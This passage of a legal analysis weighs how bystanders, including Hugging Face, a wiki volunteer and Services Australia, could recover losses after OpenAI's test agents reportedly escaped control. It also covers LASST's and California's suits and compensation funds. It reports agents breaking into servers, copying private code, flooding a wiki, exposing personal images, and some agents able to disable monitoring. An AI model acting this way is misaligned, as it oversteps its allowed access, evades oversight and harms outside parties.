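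The main reason was that the court could find no sensible place for liability to stop. The businesses proposed a limit of five miles from the leak. Cuéllar saw no reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1 miles, and suppliers and employees farther off had lost money too. The same problem could arise after an intrusion. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. If a million users each spent 15 minutes on this, with their time valued at $25 an hour, they would have lost $6.25 million in total. Their employers and customers could then claim for the delay.

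Cuéllar also worried that if liability were limited to the evacuation zone, a company could reduce its liability by keeping the zone small, perhaps by withholding information from officials. Similarly, if the law let people sue for lost time whenever an AI developer notified them, the developer could save money by notifying fewer people.

These reasons are persuasive for claims by Hugging Face's users but much less so for a claim by Hugging Face itself, which would cover only the company's work on its own servers until they were clean. The court expressly left open whether drawing lines poses the same problem in cyberspace. It cited *Dittman v UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer in negligence for financial losses after criminals stole their data. But that employer had required its employees to hand over the data, while OpenAI had no comparable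 relationship with Hugging Face's servers.

The two cases also differ in deterrence. The gas company told the court that about 50,000 other claimants alleged property damage and that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures. It therefore had good reason to prevent another leak even if the shops got nothing. After an intrusion that breaks no machines, there may be no large group of property damage claimants to create a similar incentive.

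California makes an exception for a "special relationship", which mostly means that the claimant was supposed to benefit from the transaction that went wrong. A restaurant could recover lost profits from a builder who took too long to renovate its premises, even though the landlord had hired the builder. Hugging Face was not supposed to benefit from OpenAI's test. New Jersey is more generous. Its supreme court let an airline sue over a railway fire that closed the airline's terminal for 12 hours, because the railway had particular reason to expect harm to an identifiable group that included the airline. A company that hosts AI datasets might belong to such a group when agents are looking for the answers to an AI test, but Cuéllar notes that other states have avoided New Jersey's approach.

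Australian law is also more flexible. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. The Perres' potatoes nearby stayed healthy, but the Perres lost a valuable market because Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak. Australia's High Court allowed their claim, largely because the growers at risk were a limited group and could not protect themselves. Services Australia would have difficulty showing that it could not protect itself, since the flaw was in its own website.

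Hugging Face could instead argue that its loss was not purely economic, because agents altered its servers. American courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance disputes, about whether losing software or data counts as physical damage. In *American Guarantee v Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that computers were physically damaged when they lost their programming, even though their circuits still worked. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *America Online v St. Paul Mercury* (2003). Under the Arizona court's reasoning, Hugging Face might recover the cost of rebuilding the altered servers, but it would still have trouble recovering the cost of precautionary work on systems the agents never changed.

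### Interference with a computer

The owner of a computer can also sue for trespass to chattels, which means intentionally interfering with someone's movable property without taking it altogether. In California the owner must prove that the interference harmed the property or the owner's use of it.

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California applied that requirement to unwanted messages. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employee addresses over 21 months. Intel's technical staff spent time trying to block them. The court ruled for Hamidi because Intel's computers had worked normally. Distracting employees did not injure the computers. The time spent on blocking did not count as an injury either, the court reasoned, because otherwise any owner could create an injury by paying to prevent one.

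This weakens the claim of DseWiki's operator, whose main loss was time spent dealing with unwanted posts. Agents made 13,000 edits in a week, an average of fewer than two a minute, which would not overload most servers. But the agents changed the wiki itself, whereas Hamidi's emails did not alter Intel's system. Business Today (2026) reports that over five days in June the agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100. The operator could argue that a wiki full of such pages is worth less to its readers. OpenAI would reply that the site invited the public to edit it, and that Hamidi won partly because he had used Intel's email system for its intended purpose.

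Owners have had more success in court when traffic threatened to slow their machines. In a case discussed in *Hamidi*, a company that compared auction prices was searching eBay's site about 100,000 times a day. This was only 1% to 2% of the requests eBay received, but a federal court granted a preliminary injunction because the site could slow down if other companies did the same. A website operator could make a similar argument about agents from several developers. That argument would support an injunction better than a claim for damages, because the slowdown has not happened yet.

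Some sites may have actually slowed down. Fortune reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. That number alone does not prove that the site slowed down, but the university's server records might. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, OpenAI is giving early notice to services whose availability its models may have impaired. Such a notice would be useful evidence for a service seeking compensation for a slowdown.

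Of the five test cases, Hugging Face has the best facts for a trespass to chattels claim, because it had to rebuild the servers that agents had compromised. It might recover for the repairs and for the time the servers were out of use if it could show that OpenAI interfered intentionally. It would probably recover nothing under this tort for the four private code repositories the agents copied. A California appeals court held in 2022 that workers whose private legal and medical files had allegedly been copied could not sue for trespass to chattels. As the law firm Severson explains, the files were not corrupted and the workers could still use them.

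### Investigation costs under the intrusion statutes

The statutes against computer intrusion cover Hugging Face's losses much better, provided it can meet their knowledge requirement. The California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024) lets the owner or lessee of a computer, program or data sue for damage or loss. Compensation must include what the owner reasonably and necessarily spent to check whether the intruder had altered, damaged or deleted anything, even if the check found nothing. Hugging Face could therefore claim the cost of its outside forensic specialists without showing that an agent damaged anything. The section sets no minimum loss, and the court may award lawyers' fees.

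Under section 502, only the owner or lessee of the affected computer system or data can sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if LASST proved every allegation, the law would not give it damages for Hugging Face's losses.

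Federal law defines loss more fully but sets a minimum. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* in the U.S. Code) defines loss as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. Most private claimants must show at least $5,000 of loss within one year. If ten engineers each spent 40 hours on a clean-up at $100 an hour, their employer's cost would be $40,000, so Hugging Face should pass the threshold easily.

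Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, courts count the time employees spend on repairs as a loss, even if they would have received their salaries anyway. In *United States v Middleton* (2000), a federal appeals court saw no reason why a victim's loss should depend on whether it used salaried staff or outside contractors for the same repairs. The Act is less helpful to victims whose secrets are stolen. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court said the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. The loss would probably include the cost of investigating a theft of private code but exclude the code's commercial value.

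The Act also bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of computer hardware or software. This may bar a claim that rests mainly on OpenAI's bad design of its agents or its sandbox, so the claim has to be about the intrusion.

California's section 502 is more useful than the federal statute to the holder of the storage account that agents used. A holder who paid a consultant $300 to check the account could claim that amount under section 502 if they own or lease the data or the storage space, but $300 is well short of the federal minimum. A holder who only changed the password probably has no expense to recover under either statute.

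Services Australia probably spent more than $5,000 investigating the access to its portal, although neither it nor OpenAI has published a figure. Section 502 treats a person who causes access across a border as having accessed the computer in both places, so the agency could try to sue in California if OpenAI ran the agent from there. It would still have to show that the agent lacked permission for that access, which is in dispute. Researchers who could no longer use the portal's statistics have a weaker claim, because they do not own the portal and their loss is purely economic.

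### Exposed personal information

People whose information leaks often cannot point to a financial loss. American courts have dealt with this problem mainly in lawsuits over credit bureaus and data breaches. Many of those claimants were bystanders too. Credit bureaus, for example, collect information from lenders about people who may never have dealt with the bureaus.

To sue in a US federal court, a claimant needs standing, which requires a concrete harm. *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that had compared only first and last names when marking people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Of the 8,185 people in the class, the bureau had sent misleading reports about 1,853 to other businesses during the relevant period. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only those 1,853 had standing to claim damages over the inaccurate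 files. The other 6,332 also had misleading alerts in their files, but no business had seen them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared these unseen alerts to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

The Court accepted that a harm can be concrete without being physical or financial if it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised, such as the disclosure of private information. A risk of future harm is generally not enough for damages until the harm occurs or the risk causes some separate harm, but a serious and imminent risk can support a request for an injunction.

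The person in an image that agents posted online falls somewhere between the two groups in *TransUnion*. The image left OpenAI's systems, but an unlisted link that nobody opened resembles the letter in the drawer. If strangers viewed the picture, the claim looks much more like an ordinary one for disclosure of private facts. The hosting company's records may be the only way to find out whether anyone did. Fortune reported that agents also left a user's access key in a public log at Vanderbilt, which raises the same difficulty. The user can replace the key and has probably lost little unless someone used it first.

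Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, so some claimants can sue there instead. They may still have to prove that somebody saw their information. In *Sutter Health v Superior Court* (2014), a thief stole a computer containing the records of about four million patients. California's medical privacy law allows $1,000 per patient without proof of actual loss, so the claim was potentially worth $4 billion. The appeal court dismissed it because the patients had not alleged that anyone had looked at the records.

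California's general privacy statute also provides statutory damages, which are amounts set by law. If a business's poor security exposes certain unencrypted personal data, each affected California resident can claim between $107 and $799 per incident, or the actual loss if that is greater. The state raised the range from the original $100 to $750 in January 2025 to account for inflation. A claimant does not need to have a contract with the business or prove financial loss.

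This would be a good remedy for the person pictured, but the statute covers only listed kinds of data. These include medical information and government identity numbers when linked to a name, but a photograph alone counts as biometric data only if someone uses or stores it for facial recognition. Even if all 53 images qualified and each showed one Californian, the maximum would be $42,347, which is probably too little to interest a law firm that expects OpenAI to contest the case.

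This claimant may have a better chance of compensation under European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows compensation for non-financial harm, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that losing control of personal data can itself be such a harm, in a case where outsiders had collected data from Facebook profiles. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate, so even a successful claimant would probably receive only a small award.

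Large settlements can also produce small payments. In 2017, hackers stole the data of about 147 million people from Equifax, another credit bureau. Its 2019 settlement with regulators and consumers was worth at least $575 million and potentially $700 million. People could choose free credit monitoring or, if they already had monitoring, up to $125 in cash. But the settlement initially set aside $31 million for the cash option, enough to pay $125 to only 248,000 people. Millions applied, and many later reported receiving only a few dollars.

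Credit monitoring was the better offer for most people. It lasted for at least four years and would have cost far more than a few dollars to buy. It was also cheaper for Equifax than giving everyone the retail price in cash. But credit monitoring doesn't help someone whose photograph is on an image-hosting site. That person would benefit more from help finding and removing copies.

Under the Equifax settlement, claimants could also ask for $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent protecting themselves or dealing with fraud, although this money was limited as well. A settlement does not bind later courts, but the hourly rate is a useful starting point for valuing a volunteer's work.

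### A volunteer's 40 hours

According to Business Today, DseWiki's moderator deleted pages every evening for six weeks, which added up to tens of hours. If a volunteer in the United States spent 40 hours removing agents' posts, the loss would be $1,000 at the Equifax rate of $25 an hour.

This is a fifth of the federal threshold. The volunteer would need to work 200 hours at that rate, or show that each of the 40 hours was worth $125. An experienced programmer might charge that much, so the volunteer could argue for using a professional's rate. *Middleton* offers some support, because the court focused on the repair and not on how the victim arranged it. But the victim in that case was paying salaried employees, not relying on an unpaid volunteer.

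The threshold does not apply under section 502, but unpaid work is a problem there too. Under a model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *Damages for Investigating Violations of Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2025), claimants must prove how much money they "reasonably and necessarily spent" on an investigation. The volunteer could try to claim the deletion work as ordinary damage or loss, since the statute does not limit compensation to investigation costs. Ownership could also matter, because DseWiki's operator may own the wiki's data but not the computer. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria, provides the hosting space and software.

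If the volunteer overcomes all this and hires a lawyer for 20 hours at $400 an hour, the case will cost $8,400, including $400 in court fees. Winning $1,000 would leave the volunteer $7,400 worse off unless the court also made the defendant pay those costs. Even if winning always brought full reimbursement, the volunteer would need about an 89% chance of winning to break even. A contested case against a large company would take far more than 20 hours, so the volunteer would need an even higher chance.

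The volunteer also has to show that the agents had no permission to post, even though anyone may edit the site. *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016) suggests that a letter telling the developer to stop could help show this. In that case, a federal appeals court held that a company acted without permission when it kept using Facebook's computers after receiving such a letter. The court also counted the time Facebook's employees spent responding towards the $5,000 in required losses. DseWiki's moderator could not have sent OpenAI a letter in June, because nobody had yet said publicly whose agents they were.

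### Class actions, fixed sums and small claims

Class actions are the usual remedy for claims that are too small to bring alone. Lawyers took the Equifax case because it had 147 million victims. Agent spam has affected far fewer people. Satter and Seetharaman quote a researcher, Sydney Von Arx, whose group found credible signs of agents on 23 previously unreported sites. If those sites and DseWiki had each lost $1,000, the total would be $24,000, and a lawyer who took a third would earn $8,000. Even that estimate is too high, since a site with 30 edits did not lose 40 hours. The sites would also be harder to treat as one class because they are in several countries and suffered different harms.

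Statutory damages could make individual claims worth bringing, and California already uses them against spam. Recipients of certain deceptive advertising emails can claim $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. The law does not cover wiki posts, and applying its formula to them would far overcompensate victims, who could claim the full $1 million for 15,000 edits that wasted perhaps $1,000 worth of time.

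A fixed sum for each affected site would be more sensible. At $2,500 per site, the 24 sites would receive $60,000 in total, plus legal fees. This would pay the volunteer properly without threatening any large developer. It would overpay someone who only had to delete one post, so the law might require a minimum number of posts or hours of work. The sum would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size, but the legal fees might make it take complaints seriously.

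Suing in small-claims court requires no new law. In California, an individual can claim up to $12,500 without a lawyer, and filing a $1,000 claim costs $30. If the volunteer spends ten hours preparing, valued at $25 an hour, the total cost is $280. The claim is then worth bringing if the chance of winning is above 28%, which is much lower than 89%.

The volunteer still has to prove a loss the law recognises, and a small-claims judge may be reluctant to decide a new question about unpaid work. California's small-claims courts also don't allow the usual pretrial demands for evidence, so the volunteer would have difficulty getting the agents' logs. A claimant who loses cannot appeal. The procedure is most useful when the developer has already admitted that the agents were its own and the only remaining dispute is about money. A company might then pay $1,000 to avoid sending an employee to the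 hearing.

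## Court orders and surrendered profits when victims do not sue

Hugging Face probably has a stronger claim than anyone else OpenAI's agents have harmed, but it has not sued. Its chief executive instead asked for computing power and the agents' full records, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The state of California and a nonprofit that the agents never affected went to court in the autumn. Neither appears to be asking OpenAI to pay Hugging Face anything.

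### Why a victim might not sue

A lawsuit may not be worth its cost. Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million on the clean-up, a lawsuit would cost another $1 million, and the chance of winning is 40%. The expected award is $800,000, so Hugging Face would lose $200,000 on average by suing. If the court also made OpenAI pay the legal fees whenever Hugging Face won, as section 502 of California's Penal Code allows, Hugging Face would gain an average of only $200,000 after years in court.

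Hugging Face also depends on the goodwill of AI developers. OpenAI is a customer and distributes some of its models through the platform. In a lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers could demand Hugging Face's security records and search them for evidence of carelessness that might reduce the award. Tyler Whitmer, founder of LASST, the nonprofit that sued, said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, according to Bot Mutiny.

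Platforms do sue AI developers when they have more at stake. Crowell's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* describes how the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had copied its posts to train Claude. Reddit sells access to its posts, so it could point to a market price for what it said Anthropic took. Hugging Face can't point to a market price for a few days of emergency work.

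A victim that decides not to sue can still change its mind before the deadline. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally gives victims two years to sue, and section 502 of the California Penal Code gives them three.

In the meantime, others can use California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General and local prosecutors can sue under it without having lost anything, but a private party must have lost money or property. Officials outside California have also pressed OpenAI for answers about the break-in. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced a joint demand by several states.

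### Who receives what

Compensation, restitution, disgorgement and injunctions benefit different people, though news reports often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose a developer's agents copy a company's private dataset, which normally sells for $200,000. The company spends $1 million on the clean-up. The developer uses the data to improve a product and makes an extra $3 million in profit.

Compensation covers the victim's loss, so the company would receive $1 million. Restitution returns what the developer took or its value, so the company would get $200,000. Disgorgement takes away the developer's $3 million profit. Depending on the law, that money may go to the company, the government or a public fund. An injunction might order the developer to delete the data and keep its agents out of other people's systems. Nobody receives money from an injunction, but it may protect the company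 and others from a repeat.

Governments can also seek civil penalties, which are fines that a court imposes without a criminal conviction. When California's Attorney General sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, the state and the county share the money from these penalties.

Private claimants can get only injunctions and restitution under the Unfair Competition Law. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST does not seek damages. LASST could not have recovered any under this law, and neither could Hugging Face. Hugging Face could seek restitution, but OpenAI has little to give back because the agents copied the code without depriving Hugging Face of the original.

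### LASST's suit

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026, arguing that OpenAI broke section 502 and that this was also an unlawful business practice. Section 502 requires knowledge, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agents to break in. But Lotz reports that LASST also argues OpenAI acted unfairly by making others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and a practice can be unfair without breaking another law. California courts have used several tests of unfairness. One weighs the harm to victims against the usefulness of the conduct, much as a court might in a negligence case.

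LASST first has to show that it lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says it has held three briefings on the incident for regulators, advocacy groups and the public, which took "dozens of hours" its staff would have spent on other projects.

California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023). The doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside the insurer's network. The court held that diverting paid staff can count as a loss of money or property if the organisation is responding to a threat to its genuine, existing mission. Time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it does not count.

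LASST's case is weaker in two ways. The insurer's policy directly affected doctors who belonged to the association, while OpenAI's agents did nothing to LASST or its members. LASST is also a law group that is helping to represent itself, so OpenAI will probably argue that the briefings were ordinary work or preparation for the suit. Good time records could rebut that argument. The suit will probably survive an early challenge on this point, because a court at that stage assumes the facts a claimant alleges are true.

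Federal courts are stricter. In *FDA v Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an advocacy group cannot gain the right to sue merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. That ruling does not bind California's courts.

Under the California rule, a nonprofit that pays its staff to talk about an incident may be able to sue, while the volunteer who spent 40 unpaid hours deleting agents' posts may not, because the volunteer lost time but no money. The volunteer might do better by arguing that the posts damaged the wiki itself.

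### Whether an injunction would prevent another break-in

According to Lotz, LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. OpenAI says its staff did not know where the agents were during the July break-in. If that is true, the company could have caused the same break-in without violating such an order. But if staff discovered an intrusion and let it continue, OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt.

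LASST also wants the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, and Whitmer hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models. But an order that only bans "unfair" practices gives engineers little guidance. The court could instead require OpenAI to monitor every security test and stop any test in which agents reach the internet without permission. Staff could follow that order, and a judge could check whether they had.

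The more detailed the order, the more a judge has to know about running an AI laboratory. In *Desert Healthcare District v PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeal court refused to use the Unfair Competition Law to review a complicated arrangement for paying hospitals, partly because it thought the legislature should set policy in that area. OpenAI could make the same argument, but it would be less persuasive against an order to use a monitor that OpenAI already owns.

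LASST must also show that the conduct is reasonably likely to recur. Constantin reports that LASST cites later discoveries, including a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and the intrusions into Australian government websites. These incidents happened before OpenAI tightened its controls, so they are weak evidence of whether the new controls work. OpenAI itself reported in October that some agents inside the company could disable monitoring, which is better evidence that the conduct may recur.

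### California's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November 2026. It seems to be the first suit by a US state over the incident, as Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance.

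The deception claim is the more conventional of the two. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. California has to prove only that these assurances were likely to deceive people, not that anyone relied on them.

This claim could also produce the most money. The maximum civil penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If OpenAI had instead made one misleading statement to each of a million Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge could set a much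 lower penalty for each violation. In *People v Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on the number of misleading communications.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. When Bonta's office announced a subpoena at the end of September, it alleged that OpenAI had answered earlier subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). If so, bystanders, who lack a state's power, can expect even less when they ask for records informally.

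OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, Boone reports. Its complaint that the state singled it out for an industry-wide problem is a weak legal defence, because one company's violation does not excuse another's. But the remedy is limited, because an injunction against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits avoided that problem in November by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. They also seek only an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, so they too will have to show that they lost money or property.

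News outlets had not reported a ruling in LASST's or California's suit by early December 2026.

### Whether a risk can be a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly to include anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property in a way that interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state's supreme court added in *People ex rel. Gallo v Acuna* (1997) that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable.

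Most internet users have not noticed any interference from OpenAI's agents, but the state argues that the company's tests endanger everyone with a connected computer and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

Courts have long accepted that a serious danger can be a nuisance before it hurts anyone. In the English case *R v Lister* (1857), merchants stored a large quantity of highly flammable liquid in a London warehouse. The court held that this could be a public nuisance even though there had been no fire, because the people nearby were already in danger.

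But people's fear has to be reasonable. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v Superior Court* (1996), a family claimed that electromagnetic fields from power lines were a private nuisance. California's supreme court rejected the claim because the scientific evidence did not support a reasonable belief that the fields were dangerous.

OpenAI's tests seem closer to the warehouse, since its agents have already entered other people's systems. But the count of 80 incidents does not show how large the danger is. Some may have affected nobody outside OpenAI, and the figure means little without the number of tests. The state can get an order to end the danger only if the danger still exists, so the court would need to examine OpenAI's current safeguards as well as those it had in July.

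OpenAI could also argue that a hundred separate break-ins are private wrongs rather than a public nuisance. Traditional public nuisances interfere with something people share, such as a road or a river. California's definition is broader, and its courts have applied it to hazards inside private homes. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors decades earlier, when they knew it was dangerous. That precedent helps Bonta, who alleges that OpenAI also knew of the danger. It may be easier to apply to OpenAI, because the paint companies had sold their product long ago, while OpenAI still controls its tests.

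The court in *ConAgra* ordered the companies to pay into a fund for removing lead hazards from homes. This remedy, called abatement, ends a nuisance, often at the defendant's expense. The companies later settled for $305 million. A similar order against OpenAI might require it to pay for checking systems that its agents had entered and replacing exposed passwords. The order would not repay Hugging Face for work it had already finished, because abatement does not compensate people for past losses.

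### Which profits OpenAI could have to surrender

Boone reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky business practices. Until recently, the Unfair Competition Law would have given him little basis for this. In *Korea Supply v Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company representing a bidder lost a commission of more than $30 million when South Korea bought military equipment from a competitor, allegedly because of bribes. California's supreme court refused to make the defendant surrender its profits to the company, because the company had never owned that money and the law allowed restitution but not disgorgement beyond it.

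Assembly Bill 1366, a 2023 California law, lets the Attorney General seek disgorgement, the surrender of profits, in Unfair Competition Law cases. It did not extend this remedy to private claimants. The law is probably the basis for Bonta's demand, because the usual remedy for a public nuisance is abatement. The surrendered profits go into a state fund for victims of consumer fraud. Hugging Face is a company that suffered a break-in, so it is not an obvious candidate for payment from that fund.

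Finding a profit is harder, because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage, and the intrusion did not improve its test results. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), a wrongdoer should surrender the net profit attributable to the wrong. The claimant needs evidence for at least a reasonable estimate of that profit, and the wrongdoer then bears the risk of any remaining uncertainty.

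The easiest gain to measure is the money a developer saved by leaving out a precaution, which can be calculated from its internal budgets. If monitoring its security tests would have cost $400,000 a year, a developer that didn't monitor them for a year saved $400,000, but that is a tiny amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

Careless testing may also let a developer release a product sooner. If a product came out two weeks early and earned $10 million a week in profit, the state could claim $20 million, but it would have to show that safe testing would have taken two weeks longer. The link between carelessness and profit is easier to argue for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the break-in, because OpenAI sells a version of it. Even so, most of the profit from that product presumably comes from ordinary work unrelated to the missing safeguards.

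Profit might be easier to trace under the deception claim. Suppose a million Californians pay $240 a year for a chatbot, and 1% of them would have gone elsewhere if they had known how the developer ran its tests. The deception would have brought the developer $2.4 million in annual revenue, and a court would subtract the cost of serving those customers. But this claim concerns deceived customers, not the bystanders whose servers the agents entered, so the state's best route to OpenAI's profits has little to do with the harm at Hugging Face.

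A court could also order a developer to delete its model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled those users. That remedy suits a model made from data its developer should not have used. It would be harder to justify here unless OpenAI had trained a model on what the agents took.

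### What bystanders would gain from a win

If LASST won everything it asked for, the court would issue an injunction and probably make OpenAI pay LASST's lawyers. Hugging Face would receive no money, and it might not be able to enforce the injunction because it is not a party to the case. If California won, the penalties would go to the state and county.

Still, a win could make later claims by bystanders cheaper. Under *Bernhard v Bank of America* (1942), a California case, someone who was not part of an earlier lawsuit can sometimes rely on what the court decided against the losing party. If a court found after a trial that OpenAI had knowingly caused access to Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face might not have to prove that in its own lawsuit, though it would still have to prove its losses. A settlement without an admission would not help bystanders this way, and large companies often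 settle on such terms.

The evidence LASST and the state obtain may be as valuable as the judgment. They can demand internal messages and logs that a volunteer could not afford to pursue. Other victims would benefit only if that material became public, and OpenAI would probably ask the court to keep much of it confidential.

Lawsuits by people other than the victims are better at deterring harm than repairing it. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $400,000 a year on a monitor that would reduce outsiders' expected losses from $1 million to $200,000. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the monitor saves the developer $80,000 in compensation, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. It would have one if the monitor also saved it more than $320,000 a year in expected penalties. Outsiders would then be much safer, but they would still bear $180,000 of the remaining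 $200,000 in expected losses.

A settlement with the state could do more for these victims. Bonta's office sued both OpenAI and the carmakers Hyundai and Kia under the Unfair Competition Law. It named restitution in the title of its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* against the carmakers, but not in the title of its complaint against OpenAI. The difference makes some sense, because car buyers paid the manufacturers money that a court can return, while Hugging Face and DseWiki lost time and labour that OpenAI never received. But the parties to a settlement can agree to more than a court could order. OpenAI could promise a fixed payment to each website its agents flooded, and the state could accept a smaller penalty in return.

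## Compensation funds and insurance after industrial accidents

Lawsuits have often been slow and uncertain in compensating bystanders harmed by chemical leaks, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so governments have set up other schemes. The main schemes differ in who pays, how much the payer can owe and how quickly victims get money.

| | Bhopal settlement (India, 1989) | Oil Pollution Act (US, 1990) | Price-Anderson Act (US, 1957) |
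|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Union Carbide, by agreement | The company responsible for the spill | The reactor's owner |
| Proof of fault | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed after a severe release |
| Limit | $470 million | Varies, and a company can lose its protection | About $16.3 billion |
| Source of the money | One payment by the company | The company, then a fund financed by an oil tax | Insurance, then charges on all large reactors |
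| Who may claim | People harmed by the gas, and owners of lost property or livestock | People and businesses with listed losses, including lost profits | Members of the public with injuries, property losses or evacuation costs |
| First payments | Almost eight years after the leak | 13 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion | Within days of the Three Mile Island accident |

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. The factory belonged to an Indian company in which the American corporation Union Carbide held a 50.9% stake. India's parliament gave the government the sole right to claim compensation on the victims' behalf. After a judge in New York ruled that the case belonged in India, the government sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion.

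The Indian government and Union Carbide settled in February 1989 for $470 million, much less than the government had claimed. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) recounts why the court had approved the settlement. Victims needed money urgently, and the Indian subsidiary's assets were worth less than a seventh of the settlement, so the government would have had to collect any large judgment in the United States. American courts might have refused to enforce such a judgment because Indian law imposed stricter liability on operators of hazardous factories than American law did. An agency such as Services Australia could face a similar problem if it won a case in Australia against a developer whose assets were in California.

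The court had only rough estimates of the harm. It allowed about 5 billion rupees for deaths and serious injuries, and its figures for the injuries add up to 4.3 billion. That left 700 million rupees for an estimated 3,000 deaths, or roughly $15,000 each at the settlement's exchange rate.

Some of the settlement's estimates were badly wrong. It assumed only 50,000 minor injuries, but figures given to the Parliament of India show that officials eventually made awards for 527,894, as well as for 5,295 deaths. It also assumed about 30,000 permanent disabilities, while officials accepted 4,902. In all, they accepted 574,376 claims, so the original $470 million came to about $820 per successful claim.

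Payments began in November 1992, according to the Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals' *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster*. Three years later, the government told the Rajya Sabha (1995), the upper house of parliament, that officials had decided only 255,000 of about 600,000 claims.

Meanwhile, the fund earned interest, and the dollar rose against the rupee. Officials paid claimants an average of about 27,000 rupees each, and in 2004 the Supreme Court ordered a second payment of the same size from the accumulated money. The second payment made the settlement look more generous than it was, because part of the fund's growth only offset inflation during the delay.

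In 2010 the government asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more. The court refused in 2023. It held that a court could cancel a settlement because of fraud, but could not keep it and increase the amount. In 1991 it had ruled that the government must cover any shortfall and buy medical insurance for about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The court called the government's failure to buy this insurance "gross negligence".

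Bhopal shows the danger of agreeing on a final sum before anyone has counted the victims. OpenAI had disclosed only five affected services by the end of July 2026 but had notified more than 100 organisations by late September. A settlement in August could have left most of them out unless it included a way to add money as new victims appeared.

### Oil spills and Deepwater Horizon

The US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. Under the Act, the company responsible for a spill must pay for the clean-up and for certain losses, even if it took reasonable care. Its only defences are an act of God, an act of war and the conduct of certain third parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*.

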